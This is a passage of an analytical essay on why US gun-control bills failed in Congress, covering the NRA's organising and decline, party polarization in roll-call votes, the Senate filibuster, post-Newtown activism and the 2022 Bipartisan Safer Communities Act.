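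The change was more gradual than accounts that start in 1977 suggest. In 1934 the NRA urged its members to write to Congress against a bill that would have required people to register handguns, and Congress dropped handguns from the bill. The editorials Lacombe studied go back to 1930. By 1977 many people already thought of themselves as gun owners and were used to writing letters, and the NRA's new leaders made politics the organisation's main purpose.

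The NRA also made it easier for members to vote on guns alone. It grades candidates from A to F, partly on their answers to a questionnaire. Most voters don't know how their senator voted on a gun amendment, and a grade saves them from having to find out. The grades also let the NRA threaten senators. Before the Manchin-Toomey vote, it emailed every senator to say that it would count the vote in its grades. Senators may have overestimated how much a bad grade would hurt them, but they could be sure that many gun owners would hear about it.

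The NRA also promoted the idea that the Second Amendment gives individuals, and not only state militias, the right to bear arms. In the 1990s it funded a group of academics who argued for this view and offered a $25,000 prize for the best essay on it. Fifty-eight of the 87 law review articles published on the amendment in that decade took the individual-rights view. By February 2008, 73 percent of Americans and 91 percent of gun owners told Gallup that the amendment guaranteed individuals the right to own guns, and the Supreme Court agreed that June. The NRA deserves only part of the credit, since others had argued for this view too. But the idea gave gun owners a reason to see an ordinary regulation as a violation of their rights.

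### The missing movement

The NRA's strength is only part of the explanation, because gun control had tens of millions of supporters, many of whom had lost someone to a shooting. In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asked why they had not formed a movement of similar size. Americans told pollsters that they wanted strict gun laws but behaved as though they didn't care, which she called the "participation paradox".

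Goss estimated that national and state gun-control groups together had at most 268,000 members in the early 2000s, about 7 percent of the NRA's membership. Mothers Against Drunk Driving had 3.2 million in 1995. Goss also found that the Washington Post used phrases such as "gun control movement" 19 times between 1977 and early 2002, and similar phrases for the movement against abortion 412 times. Of the 3,247 stories about gun control that the New York Times indexed from 1958 to 2000, only 13 percent mentioned any sign of an organised public, even when a lobbyist's letter to the editor counted as one.

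She didn't think gun-control supporters lacked passion. In a 1987 poll, 9 percent of people said they cared enough to take part personally in a movement for gun control, and 10 percent said the same about a movement against it. But in a 1996 survey that she analyzed, people who favoured gun rights had acted at roughly double the rate of those who favoured gun control, for example by joining a group or writing to a member of Congress. Since similar shares on each side had said they were willing, the gap was probably because gun-rights supporters had someone asking them to act.

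This is a fair inference, although it is easy to say you would join a movement, and some of the 9 percent would have stayed at home whoever asked. Goss replies that people sometimes become committed only after they join a group. Good organisations make their members care more, which is also how Lacombe thinks the NRA worked.

Gun-control groups had a harder job than the NRA. They were offering public safety, which everyone would enjoy whether or not they had helped. The groups also had no rifles or shooting ranges to attract members. The gains in safety were uncertain, and people tend to feel a threatened loss more keenly than a possible gain. Gun-control groups also couldn't appeal to a shared identity as the NRA could, since few people define themselves by not owning a gun.

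But in *Policy, Politics, and Paradox*, Goss (2004) also blames the choices their leaders made. In the 1970s, they sought strict, comprehensive laws from Congress. This made sense as policy, since criminals can get around a weak law or buy guns in a state with no law. But the strategy made much less political sense, because the American constitution divides power in ways that make big national changes very difficult. The groups could have started with modest laws and added to them, or won in friendly cities and states first. Each small victory would have given local members something to do and a reason to stay.

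The NRA and its state affiliates went from one legislature to the next, winning laws that made it easier to carry a concealed gun, stopped cities from passing their own gun rules and protected gun manufacturers from lawsuits.

The early gun-control leaders' ambitions also helped the NRA describe them as a threat. One group founded in the 1970s was called the National Coalition to Ban Handguns. In a 1996 survey that Goss cites, 57 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that registering handguns would lead the government to try to confiscate them. Senator Grassley's "slippery slope" argument against the 2013 amendment appealed to this fear, which some gun-control campaigners had given people reason to hold.

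Legislatures often pass gun laws without a movement, which weakens the missing-movement explanation. Goss herself notes that states had about 275 gun-control laws by 2000, nearly 40 percent of them from before 1970, and that elected officials had usually initiated them. She argues only that a movement makes strong laws more likely, especially when the opposition is well organised. After 2012 gun-control supporters built much larger groups, so the gap she described has narrowed.

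### How much of it was money?

Many Democrats prefer a simpler explanation. After a school shooting in Nashville in 2023, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said Congress's refusal to renew the assault weapons ban was "all about money".

It is hard to believe that money explains the gun lobby's influence, because the sums were small. Lobbying on guns was tiny compared with lobbying by finance or health. Bouton and colleagues found that it was only 19 percent of lobbying by the construction industry, which is not usually seen as especially powerful. Campaign contributions connected with guns, the environment and abortion added up to about 1.5 percent of those from finance. In 2000, when the NRA was working hard to elect George W. Bush, it gave close to $3 million to Republican campaigns.

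Another version of the argument is that the NRA speaks for the gun manufacturers who fund it. The NRA could not easily have ignored these donors, but it could have survived without them. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, calculated in 2011 that the NRA had received between $14.7 million and $38.9 million from "corporate partners" in the gun industry. The NRA's revenue at the time was more than $200 million a year, according to KPBS (2013), so even the higher figure, received in a single year, would have been less than a fifth of the total.

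Money did matter indirectly, by helping the NRA reach gun owners and keep them active. This probably did more for the NRA than its donations to politicians. Magazines, training programmes and lobbyists in fifty states are expensive, and gun-control groups had far less than $200 million a year to spend on their equivalents.

The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, prefers this account because an organisation that represents millions of committed citizens looks better than one that buys votes. It reported Pew's figures on activism with satisfaction and told members that the findings "should come as no surprise". Still, the surveys and the spending figures support this account.

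### What happened when the NRA declined

A crisis that began in 2018 tested how much gun politics depended on the NRA. Colleagues accused Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organization since 1991, of misusing its money, and in April 2019 its president, Oliver North, lost a struggle to force him out. In August 2020 the attorney general of New York, where the NRA has its charter, sued to dissolve it. The NRA filed for bankruptcy and tried to move to Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the NRA had not filed it in good faith.

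A New York judge later ruled out dissolving the NRA but let the rest of the lawsuit continue. LaPierre announced his resignation days before the trial began in January 2024. The jury found that he had misspent $5.4 million, and he had to repay more than $4 million of it. The judge then barred him for ten years from running the organisation.

Members left and donors gave less. The NRA's income from dues roughly halved between 2018 and 2022. It spent more than $50 million on the 2016 elections, less than $30 million in 2020, and less again in 2024. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 58 percent in 2015 to 48 percent in August 2019.

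The NRA's decline has not made gun control much easier to pass, which suggests that its money and threats were not what kept Congress from acting. In 2022 Congress passed a modest gun law that the NRA opposed, but the law did not require background checks for most private sales. In 2025 Congress abolished the $200 federal tax on buying a silencer, starting in January 2026.

One reason is that gun ownership did not fall when the NRA got into trouble. Gallup found a gun in 42 percent of homes in both 2017 and 2025. The share of voters who said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on guns rose from 24 percent in 2017 to 29 percent in 2024, although this includes people on both sides of the issue. Someone who has thought of himself as a gun owner for thirty years doesn't stop because the head of the NRA spent its money on private jets, and he can join a rival such as Gun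 Owners of America.

The NRA's opponents also needed much more from Congress than the NRA did. To preserve the existing law on private sales, gun-rights supporters needed only 41 senators to keep voting no. Even a weakened NRA had little trouble finding them among Republicans, most of whom no longer needed a warning from it.

So the NRA's decline is weaker evidence about its earlier importance than it first appears. The NRA may have been essential for building a large, politically active group of gun owners, but much less important once that group existed and had a party to vote for. Gun rights survived the NRA's decline, as one would expect under Lacombe's account, but one would also expect this if Republican senators had opposed gun control all along for their own reasons.

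## When did guns become a party issue, and why did later bills fail too?

Republicans in Congress used to be more divided on gun control. In November 1993, 16 of the 44 Republican senators who voted supported the Brady Act, which created the background-check system. Four Republican senators supported the Manchin-Toomey amendment in 2013, and one voted for universal background checks in 2016. Meanwhile, the Democrats who used to side with the NRA almost disappeared from Congress. Political scientists call this alignment of positions with parties partisan polarization, and it changed which politicians had reason to fear gun voters.

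### How the Brady Act got past a filibuster

In the early 1990s members of Congress divided over guns by region as well as by party. In May 1994 most House members from cities and suburbs voted for the assault weapons ban, while most from rural, Western or Southern districts voted against it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House, voted for the ban.

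Republican support for background checks was growing at the time. Los Angeles Times' *Brady Bill OKd by House; Gun Lobby Set Back* reports that supporters won the key House vote in 1991 with 40 more Democrats and 56 more Republicans than in 1988. The Senate passed a similar bill that year with 67 votes. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, had helped write it, but the bill died because President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto.

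When the bill came back under Clinton, most Republican senators filibustered it. Supporters tried twice on Friday 19 November 1993 to end debate. On the first try they got 48 Democrats and nine Republicans, three votes short (Los Angeles Times, 1993), and the bill seemed dead for the year. The next day the Republicans gave up and the Senate passed it by 63 to 36. The Los Angeles Times' *In Surprise Shift, Senate Ends GOP Filibuster, OKs Brady Bill* (1993) names seven Republicans who switched, including the conservative Strom Thurmond of South Carolina.

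They seem to have switched because they feared public opinion. Polls showed overwhelming support for the bill, even among NRA members. George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, had threatened to bring the Senate back after Thanksgiving. Republicans would then have had to go on record again as blocking a bill that the public linked with fighting crime. "We were realistic," said Dole, who voted no himself, according to another Los Angeles Times report (1993). In return, Republicans got a promise of a later vote on some of their objections and a small change to the bill. Biden, who was to negotiate the final text with the House, immediately said he would drop the change.

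Most of the conditions people usually blame for the 2013 defeat were also present in 1993. The NRA lobbied hard against a popular bill, and opponents had enough votes to block it under the 60-vote rule. The 1993 filibuster collapsed because some Republicans thought blocking the bill would hurt them more than letting it pass. Mitchell also threatened them with one recorded vote after another. In 2013 Senate leaders agreed to a single vote, after which opponents could move on to other business.

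### Three decades of roll calls

The table shows how many members of each party voted for the main gun-control measures. The House figures for the 1990s come from ProPublica's *House Vote 564* and *House Vote 156*, and the party split for 2019 comes from the Human Rights Campaign's *Bipartisan Background Checks Act of 2019*. Percentages are shares of those who voted, and the Senate's Democrats include the independents who caucused with them.

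| Measure | Chamber | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Act, 1993 | House | 184 of 253 (73%) | 54 of 173 (31%) | 238–189 |
| Brady Act, 1993 | Senate | 47 of 55 (85%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 63–36 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | House | 177 of 254 (70%) | 38 of 175 (22%) | 216–214 |
| Crime bill containing the ban, 1994 (deciding procedural vote) | Senate | 55 of 56 (98%) | 6 of 44 (14%) | 61–39 |
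| Manchin-Toomey, 2013 | Senate | 50 of 55 (91%) | 4 of 45 (9%) | 54–46 |
| Manchin-Toomey, 2015 | Senate | 44 of 45 (98%) | 4 of 53 (8%) | 48–50 |
| Universal checks, 2016 | Senate | 43 of 46 (93%) | 1 of 54 (2%) | 44–56 |
| Universal checks (H.R. 8), 2019 | House | 232 of 234 (99%) | 8 of 196 (4%) | 240–190 |
| Universal checks (H.R. 8), 2021 | House | 219 of 220 (over 99%) | 8 of 210 (4%) | 227–203 |
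| Longer time for checks (H.R. 1446), 2021 | House | 217 of 219 (99%) | 2 of 210 (1%) | 219–210 |

The two 1994 votes are hard to compare because the House voted on the ban alone, while the Senate was deciding the fate of a $30 billion crime bill that was a priority for Clinton. Party loyalty probably mattered more in the Senate for that reason. In November 1993 the Senate had approved the ban itself by 56 to 43, according to Vote Smart.

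In the House, the gap between the parties on background checks grew from about 42 points in 1993 to 95 points in 2019. This may be partly because the Brady Act covered sales by dealers, while H.R. 8 would have extended checks to sales between private individuals. Votes on assault weapons bans allow a closer comparison. In 1994, 38 Republicans voted for the ban and 77 Democrats voted against it. When the House passed a new ban in 2022, two Republicans voted for it and five Democrats voted against it, according to Courthouse News.

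Democrats also mostly stopped voting for the gun lobby's own bills. In 2005, 59 House Democrats voted to protect gun makers from lawsuits, according to Giroux in *Gun Background Check Votes Highlight Growing Party Polarization*. In 2011, 43 voted to make states honour each other's concealed-carry permits, but only six voted for a similar bill in 2017.

Guns became a party issue gradually. The parties already disagreed in 1993, but both had large dissenting minorities. Most of the Republican dissenters had gone by 2013, and most of the Democratic ones by 2017.

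Many politicians never changed their minds, and voters replaced them with people from the other party. The dissenting Democrats of the 1990s mostly came from rural districts that had long voted Democratic but later stopped. In the Senate, Democrats lost nine seats in the 2014 elections, six of them held by supporters of Manchin-Toomey. Those six losses account for the amendment's fall from 54 votes to 48, as the number of Republicans in favour stayed at four.

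Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey voted for both House background-check bills in 2019 as a Democrat, then became a Republican and voted against nearly identical versions of both in 2021. He represented the same district each time, so the change of party probably explains the change of vote, although one case can't show how often party decides votes.

### Voters divided over gun rights but not over checks

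Ordinary voters have also divided by party, but only on some gun questions. Since 1993, Pew has asked whether it is more important to protect gun rights or to control gun ownership. Around 2000, Republicans were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose gun rights. By 2017 the gap was more than 50 points, and nearly all the change came from Republicans.

In Pew's figures for 2013, the two parties' voters hardly differed on background checks. In a survey that February, the public as a whole split 50% to 46% between controlling guns and protecting gun rights, but favoured checks on private sales and sales at gun shows by 83% to 15% (Pew Research Center).

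When the Senate voted the amendment down, people's reactions resembled their answers to the general question much more than their answers about background checks. Pew also found that reactions differed only modestly between states whose senators had voted yes and states whose senators had voted no. If senators had been closely following opinion in their states, the differences should have been larger.

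When people answer the general question, they are in effect saying which side they are on, and a bill can make them treat background checks the same way. Many Republicans who liked the idea of checks in 2013 didn't want Congress to pass the bill, and party voting on the ballot measures in Maine and Nevada suggests that this effect grew once a campaign began.

Political scientists call it "issue evolution" when an issue becomes a lasting part of what divides two parties. *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?* (2023), a study of letters to newspapers about guns, describes how this draws in people with no special reason to care. In a polarized country, someone who has never owned a gun may see a new proposal as an attack by the other party and respond out of dislike for that party. In the study's account, mass shootings and changes in the law set off these reactions, and polarization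 makes people ready to react. The study explains why supporters of gun control became more active, not why opponents did. If polarization affected Republicans without guns in the same way, a Republican senator in 2013 had to consider many more people than the readers of *American Rifleman*.

### What sorting does to the intensity mechanism

An intense minority can threaten a politician only if its members might otherwise vote for her. In the invented example of the senator, 15 percent of the bill's 100,000 opponents would switch their vote over it, compared with 1 percent of its 850,000 supporters. Voting yes would therefore lose her 15,000 votes, and voting no would lose her 8,500.

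Suppose she is a Democrat, and that over twenty years 80,000 of those opponents have become loyal Republicans. Only 20,000 would still consider voting for her, so if 15 percent of them leave her for voting yes, she loses 3,000 votes. Loyal partisans among the bill's supporters won't switch either. If they make up half of the 850,000, and 1 percent of the others would leave her for voting no, she loses 4,250. Voting yes now loses her fewer votes, although nobody in the example cares any less about guns.

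This fits the record of House Democrats. Almost all of them voted for H.R. 8 in 2019 and 2021, including many in competitive districts. Siding with gun owners wasn't much protection for those who still did. Collin Peterson and four other Democrats voted in 2019 against the bill to allow more time for checks, and all five lost their seats in strongly Republican districts in 2020. Their seats were already at risk, so the votes may have helped them, but not enough to win.

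Voters who have already sorted into parties by their views on guns can still affect a general election through turnout. A gun owner who would never vote for a Democrat might stay home unless a gun bill angers him. But an extra Republican vote reduces a Democrat's margin by half as much as one of her own voters switching sides.

For a Republican senator, the danger shifts to the primary. Gun owners can punish him there without helping a Democrat, so party loyalty no longer restrains them. In its analysis of the 2013 vote, Gallup pointed out that most residents of a state may favour background checks while the voters who choose the senator's party nominee oppose them. Giroux likewise reports that votes on gun control have become more important to winning primaries.

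Joshua Blank, research director of the Texas Politics Project, a polling group at the University of Texas, blames this for his state's loose gun laws. In an article quoted by The Trace, he said the system favours a small group of very conservative voters, who dominate Republican primaries because few other people vote in them and because legislators draw districts to keep seats safe. US senators run statewide, so district boundaries don't affect them, but low primary turnout does.

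Toomey's behaviour after 2013 is some evidence of pressure from inside the party. He kept saying he supported his bill, but he didn't reintroduce it, and when Democrats forced a second vote in December 2015 he said he had not wanted to "cut in front of a colleague". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Toomey background check bill falls short in Senate* reports that gun owners had pressed him to leave the issue alone. He was about to run for re-election in a state that Obama had carried twice, so the general election gave him a reason to promote the bill. But the bill had no chance of passing, which gave him a reason not to promote it that was unrelated to party pressure.

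Other evidence counts against the idea that fear of primaries explains the Republican votes. If it did, Republicans should vote more pro-gun as elections approach, but Bouton and colleagues found no significant change of this kind in votes from 1994 to 2012. Mike Johanns of Nebraska and Saxby Chambliss of Georgia both voted no in 2013, although they had already announced their retirement and had no primary to fear.

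But primary voters can influence the Senate without frightening sitting senators, by refusing to nominate candidates who favour gun control. A senator who won such a primary may sincerely oppose background checks and would vote no even just before retiring. The intensity of gun voters would then explain who becomes a Republican senator, and looking for changes in how senators vote over their careers would miss this effect.

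### Would a different Senate have passed the bills?

Commentators on the left often blame the Senate itself. Each state has two senators, so Wyoming's roughly half a million people have as many as California's nearly 40 million. According to The Century Foundation, a liberal think tank, the largest state had about 12 times as many people as the smallest when the first Congress met, and now has 66 times as many.

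The think tank quotes a calculation the New Republic published after the 2013 vote. If each senator represents half the people in their state, the 54 who voted yes represented about 194 million of the fifty states' roughly 313 million people. That is about 62 percent of the population, compared with 54 percent of senators. Equal representation of states therefore reduced the supporters' share of the vote by about 8 points.

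That 62 percent is close to the 65 percent who told Gallup that the Senate should have passed the measure, and just above the three-fifths that the amendment needed. Manchin-Toomey would have narrowly passed under the 60-vote rule if senators' votes had been weighted by population. Without that weighting, it would still have passed if it had needed only a simple majority.

The Senate had approved similar proposals by simple majorities before. In May 1999 it voted 48 to 47 for an amendment by Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, that included provisions on background checks at gun shows (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00118*). In March 2004 a Republican-controlled Senate voted 53 to 46 for John McCain's amendment to require checks on all sales at gun shows (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00025*). Neither became law. The Senate voted down the bill that contained McCain's amendment.

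The 60-vote rule mattered much less to the failure of bills after 2013. Democrats brought Manchin-Toomey back on 3 December 2015, the day after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. They offered it as an amendment to a budget bill that would have repealed parts of Obama's health-care law. Obama was sure to veto the bill, so nobody expected the amendment to change the law. It needed 60 votes under budget rules and failed 48 to 50 (U.S. Senate (2015), *Senate Floor Activity*). Mark Warner of Virginia, who was absent, said he would have voted yes (Warner (2015), in *Statement of Sen. Warner*). With his vote, the amendment would still have lost 49 to 50.

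In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a gay nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and his colleagues spoke for almost 15 hours to force votes on gun laws. His proposal for universal background checks got 44 votes. Minott (2016), in *All Four Gun Proposals Fail in the Senate*, lists Manchin, Tester and Heitkamp among the opponents, and Mark Kirk as the only Republican in favour. Fortune's *A Divided Senate Blocks Gun Control Reforms After Orlando Shootings* (2016) reports that only a handful of senators had changed position on similar proposals since December. One was Kelly Ayotte, who faced a close race in New Hampshire and now backed a ban on gun sales to people on the terrorist watch list.

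Both times, a Republican alternative from Chuck Grassley got 53 votes. It would have increased funding for the existing background-check system, but Democrats objected that it also weakened the rules on buyers with mental illness. Without the 60-vote threshold, the Senate would have adopted Grassley's plan both times and still rejected universal checks.

Then Democrats won the House, where Republican leaders had blocked a vote for years. The House passed H.R. 8 in February 2019, but it stayed on the Senate's calendar until it expired (LegiScan's *Votes*). No one had to filibuster it, because the Republican majority leader, Mitch McConnell, decided which bills came up. It would probably have failed anyway, because Democrats held 47 seats and only two of the four Republicans who had supported Manchin-Toomey, Collins and Toomey, were still in the Senate.

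The filibuster's role is clearest in the next Congress. By 2021 Democrats had the House, the presidency and 50 Senate seats, with the vice president to break ties. The House passed H.R. 8 again on 11 March. It also passed H.R. 1446, which would have ended the rule that lets a dealer complete a sale after three business days if the FBI hasn't answered. Dylann Roof had bought a gun that way before he killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. Axios' *House votes to expand gun background checks* (2021) said neither bill was likely to become law because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. H.R. 8 reached the Senate calendar on 25 May 2022, the day after the shooting in Uvalde, but never got a vote there (LegiScan's *Votes*).

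H.R. 8 might not have had a majority even then. It resembled Murphy's proposal, which Manchin, Tester, Collins and Toomey had all rejected. The milder Manchin-Toomey text would probably have won all 50 Democrats and the two Republican supporters still in the Senate. If so, the 60-vote rule kept it from becoming law in 2021 and 2022. In 2013, by contrast, a bill that passed the Senate would still have had to pass a Republican House whose leaders didn't want to hold a vote on it.

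These counts assume that senators would have voted the same way if their votes had decided the outcome. A Democrat from a conservative state could support Manchin-Toomey in 2013 to please his party, knowing it would fail, but might have hesitated to cast the fiftieth vote for it. Opponents in swing states also had a reason to hesitate before casting the deciding vote against it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

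### Weighing party, rules and intensity

The share of Republican senators who supported a bill mattered more than the 60-vote threshold. If 36 percent of them had supported the later proposals, the same share that supported the Brady Act, Manchin-Toomey would have got about 66 votes in 2013 and 63 in 2015, and Murphy's bill about 62 in 2016, all enough to pass the threshold. Abolishing the threshold would have changed only the 2013 result. Intensity, in the usual sense of fear of losing gun voters in a general election, probably changed one or two Democratic votes in 2013, and by 2019 there were hardly any left to change.

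Some conservatives think such comparisons miss the point. A National Review article reposted by the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, argues that gun control fails because supporting it loses a politician many more votes than it gains, not because of the filibuster or small states. That describes the fears of rural Democrats in the 1990s well. It is less convincing for Democrats in 2021, because most of their angriest gun-owning constituents were already voting Republican. It also can't explain why 16 Republicans voted for the Brady Act when the NRA was at least as feared as it is now.

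It is much harder to say why Republicans became so united. Some senators who voted no in 2013 said their constituents had told them to, according to Scientific American's *Senators Who Opposed Background Checks Voted Against Their Constituents*, and senators who go by calls to their offices hear mostly from committed constituents. Others may have thought the bill was bad. Toomey told journalists in Pennsylvania a few weeks after the vote that some of his colleagues hadn't wanted to be seen helping Obama. That can't be the whole explanation, because 188 of 196 House Republicans still voted no in 2019, when Donald Trump was president, though Democrats had written that bill.

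Roll calls can't separate these motives, because a senator who fears a primary challenge, one who dislikes the bill and one who wants to deny the other party a victory all vote no. The motives also reinforce one another. The NRA spent decades persuading gun owners that gun control threatened them, those gun owners became an important part of the Republican Party, and the party then chose candidates who agreed with them. The partisanship blamed for the defeats after 2013 may therefore be a result of gun owners' intensity. But the parties were also moving apart on abortion, taxes and the environment in the same years, and they might have split over guns without the NRA.

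## Have supporters of gun control become as committed as opponents?

From the 1970s until at least 2013, opponents of gun control wrote to officials and gave money more readily than supporters did. The intensity explanation depends on that gap. There is now fair evidence that supporters have caught up in some forms of activism, and that the party divide over guns helped them.

### Letters to four newspapers

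Much of the evidence comes from the letters collected for *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?* The researchers gathered every letter about gun laws they could find in The Arizona Republic, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times between 1930 and 2019. They found 5,179, including 4,441 from 1980 or later, and recorded which side each writer took.

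Until the mid-2000s, pro-gun letters outnumbered letters for gun control by two or three to one. Between 2009 and 2010, letters for gun control rose from about a third of the total to about half, and they stayed ahead for the rest of the decade. The researchers describe the old ratio as having roughly reversed, which may slightly overstate the change between 2009 and 2010.

The number of letters also grew. Shootings cause spikes, so the researchers looked at the three quietest years of each decade. In those years, the four papers averaged 4 letters a year in the 1960s, 19 in the 1970s and 1980s, 60 in the 1990s, 46 in the 2000s and 104 in the 2010s. Supporters of gun control accounted for the entire increase in the 2010s.

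The researchers then checked whether the same thing had happened with contacting elected officials, using three surveys that asked about it in similar words.

| | 1996 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-control supporters who had contacted an official about guns | 4.0% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Gun-rights supporters who had done so | 6.9% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Gun-control supporters' share of everyone who had done so | 41.3% | 52.4% | 60.4% |

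The 1996 survey asked about the past five years and the other two about the past twelve months, so the surveys are useful mainly for comparing the two sides within each year. In 2017 gun-rights supporters were still slightly more likely to have contacted an official, and gun-control supporters made up most of the callers only because there were more of them. Gun-control supporters had a small lead in 2018, but that survey covered the months after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, when students organised protests across the country. It is safer to say that the two sides were about level by 2017 than that their positions had reversed.

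### Why supporters started writing

The researchers think mass shootings and looser gun laws made supporters of gun control feel threatened, and that polarization spread the reaction. From the mid-2000s, a growing share of the letters for gun control mentioned mass shootings. Over the same years, many states stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed gun, and more letters blamed such laws for making people less safe.

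Most of this evidence rests on timing, and many other things changed in those years. The best test compares states. Between 2004 and 2012, a disproportionate number of the letters attacking looser laws appeared in the Arizona and Atlanta papers. Arizona and Georgia had just allowed guns in bars, and Arizona's legislature had tried to allow them on college campuses. If national news alone had moved people to write, the letters would have been spread more evenly.

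The evidence of polarization is that supporters of gun control became more hostile to the Republican Party in their letters. They had always been hostile to the NRA and its allies, and the level of that hostility did not change.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Mothers did write more letters, but men who favoured gun control increased their letter-writing even more than women did. Well-funded organisations came too late to have started the trend. In 2010 the five main national gun-control groups had a combined budget of about $12 million, almost unchanged in five years.

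### Who writes to a newspaper

Letters to the editor are a sign of intensity, but very few people write them, and those who do tend to be educated and follow politics. Even 104 letters a year is only two a week across four large newspapers.

Editors also choose which letters to print, but the researchers doubt that this explains the change, because all four papers moved from a pro-gun majority to a gun-control majority. They also doubt that conservatives stopped reading newspapers, since a 2012 survey found that 40 percent of daily newspaper readers called themselves conservative and only 22 percent liberal. The survey is weaker evidence, because people can keep reading a newspaper while taking their political opinions to Facebook or talk radio. Letters from pro-gun men kept falling after 2010, although gun ownership did not fall, which suggests that some of these men had moved their arguments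 elsewhere.

Supporters of gun control also seem to have taken the lead in letters to newspapers earlier than in other kinds of activism. In Pew's 2013 surveys, gun-rights supporters were still ahead in contacting officials and far ahead in giving money. So when the Senate rejected the Manchin-Toomey amendment that year, supporters of gun control already led in published letters, but probably not in contacting senators.

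### Guns still rank low as a voting issue

Supporters' commitment to gun control has grown much more than the importance voters give to guns. Ashley Koning, who runs the polling centre at Rutgers University, said in 2024 that voters usually don't name guns among the issues that matter most to them, except for younger voters (WUSF's *Why doesn't gun violence move voters like other issues?*). When Gallup (2024) asked registered voters that September how much each of a long list of issues would influence their vote for president, the economy came first, followed by democracy and then terrorism and national security.

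The 2026 midterm elections were similar. Exit polls put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. NRA spokesman Justin Davis said guns had polled at only 1 to 3 percent as an issue beforehand (Clements 2026, *Gun-Grabbers Smell Blood After Democratic Midterm Sweep*). Davis had an interest in saying so after a Democratic victory, but his figure is close to what Gallup found in earlier years.

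The numbers are much higher when pollsters ask about guns alone. In May 2026, 43 percent of registered voters told Napolitan News Service (2026) that gun laws would be very important to their vote for Congress. PRRI, a research institute that polls on religion and politics, found that 41 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun laws.

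PRRI's two figures are nearly equal, which is a change from the picture of one passionate side and one indifferent one. But a Democrat who insists on a candidate who favours gun control will now rarely meet a Democratic nominee who doesn't, so she rarely has to choose between the issue and her party. Her answer doesn't show whether she would vote for a Republican who favoured background checks over a Democrat who opposed them, which is what it would take to frighten a Democratic senator.

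### The groups formed after Newtown

The day after the Newtown shooting, Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. It soon merged with Michael Bloomberg's Mayors Against Illegal Guns to form Everytown for Gun Safety. In January 2013 Gabrielle Giffords and her husband, Mark Kelly, founded the group now called Giffords. By 2019 the national gun-control groups had a combined budget of $162 million, more than thirteen times the 2010 figure.

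Moms Demand Action and Everytown supplied much of what Kristin Goss had found missing from the earlier movement. Moms Demand Action's local chapters give volunteers something to do between elections, and Everytown publishes a voter guide, as the NRA does. Everytown also encourages volunteers to run for office. In 2026, by its count, 447 ran in 44 states and won 325 of the 403 races called by 6 November (Clements). Some of those wins must be due to a very good year for Democrats.

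Everytown said it had spent more than $53 million on the 2026 midterms, more than the NRA, Gun Owners of America or the gun industry's trade association. That is about what the NRA spent in 2016, its biggest year. *Bloomberg Pumps More Cash Into Everytown As Group Spends Big in Midterms* (Knighton, 2026), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, put Bloomberg's contribution for midterm advertising at $22 million. If that is part of the $53 million, he paid for about two-fifths of it, so the total is weak evidence of how many voters care.

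The money also went to one party. *Gun safety groups jump into midterms with $10 million assist for Democrats* (Solender, 2026) describes a campaign to help Democrats running for the House. Everytown (2026) announced a further $3 million with the Democratic Governors Association to elect governors in battleground states. The NRA of the early 1990s still had Democrats in Congress to support, while Everytown has very few Republicans to support.

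### What Congress passed in 2022

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The school shooting in Uvalde happened ten days later. Two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Kyrsten Sinema, negotiated a bill with two Republicans, John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Every Democrat voted for the resulting Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which passed the Senate by 65 to 33 on 23 June and then the House by 234 to 193. President Biden signed it on 25 June.

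Fifteen Republican senators also voted for the 2022 Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 31 percent of those who voted. That share was close to the 36 percent who supported the Brady Act and far above the share in any gun control vote in between. One of the fifteen was Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, who spoke openly about his party's losses in the suburbs. Bob Dole's colleagues had made a similar calculation in 1993. Election timing probably helped as well. Only two of the fifteen, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, faced voters that November, and four were retiring.

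The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 changed background checks in two ways. For buyers under 21, the FBI now has to ask state and local authorities about juvenile and mental health records, and if something turns up it has up to ten business days to investigate, instead of three. The Act also broadened the definition of a dealer from people who sell guns mainly for "livelihood and profit" to anyone who sells them "to predominantly earn a profit". People who regularly sell guns on the side therefore need a licence and have to run checks.

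It also made gun trafficking and buying a gun on someone else's behalf specific federal crimes, and barred many people convicted of violence against a dating partner for five years from having a gun. States got $750 million for programmes such as red-flag laws, and those without such laws could spend it on other programmes, such as drug courts. Schools and mental health services got billions more.

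The Act did not require checks on any private sales, including the gun-show and advertised sales that Manchin and Toomey's proposal would have covered. It did not ban assault weapons or large magazines, and it left 18 as the federal minimum age for buying a rifle from a dealer. It required almost nothing new of an adult gun owner selling a rifle to a friend. Maine's voters made a similar distinction when they rejected Question 3 and later approved a red-flag law.

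The letters study credits sustained activism by gun-control supporters with a pivotal role in passing the Act. That is plausible, since the Newtown shooting was at least as shocking and led to no federal law. But the 2022 bill was much weaker than the 2013 one on the point gun owners objected to most, which could also help explain why it passed.

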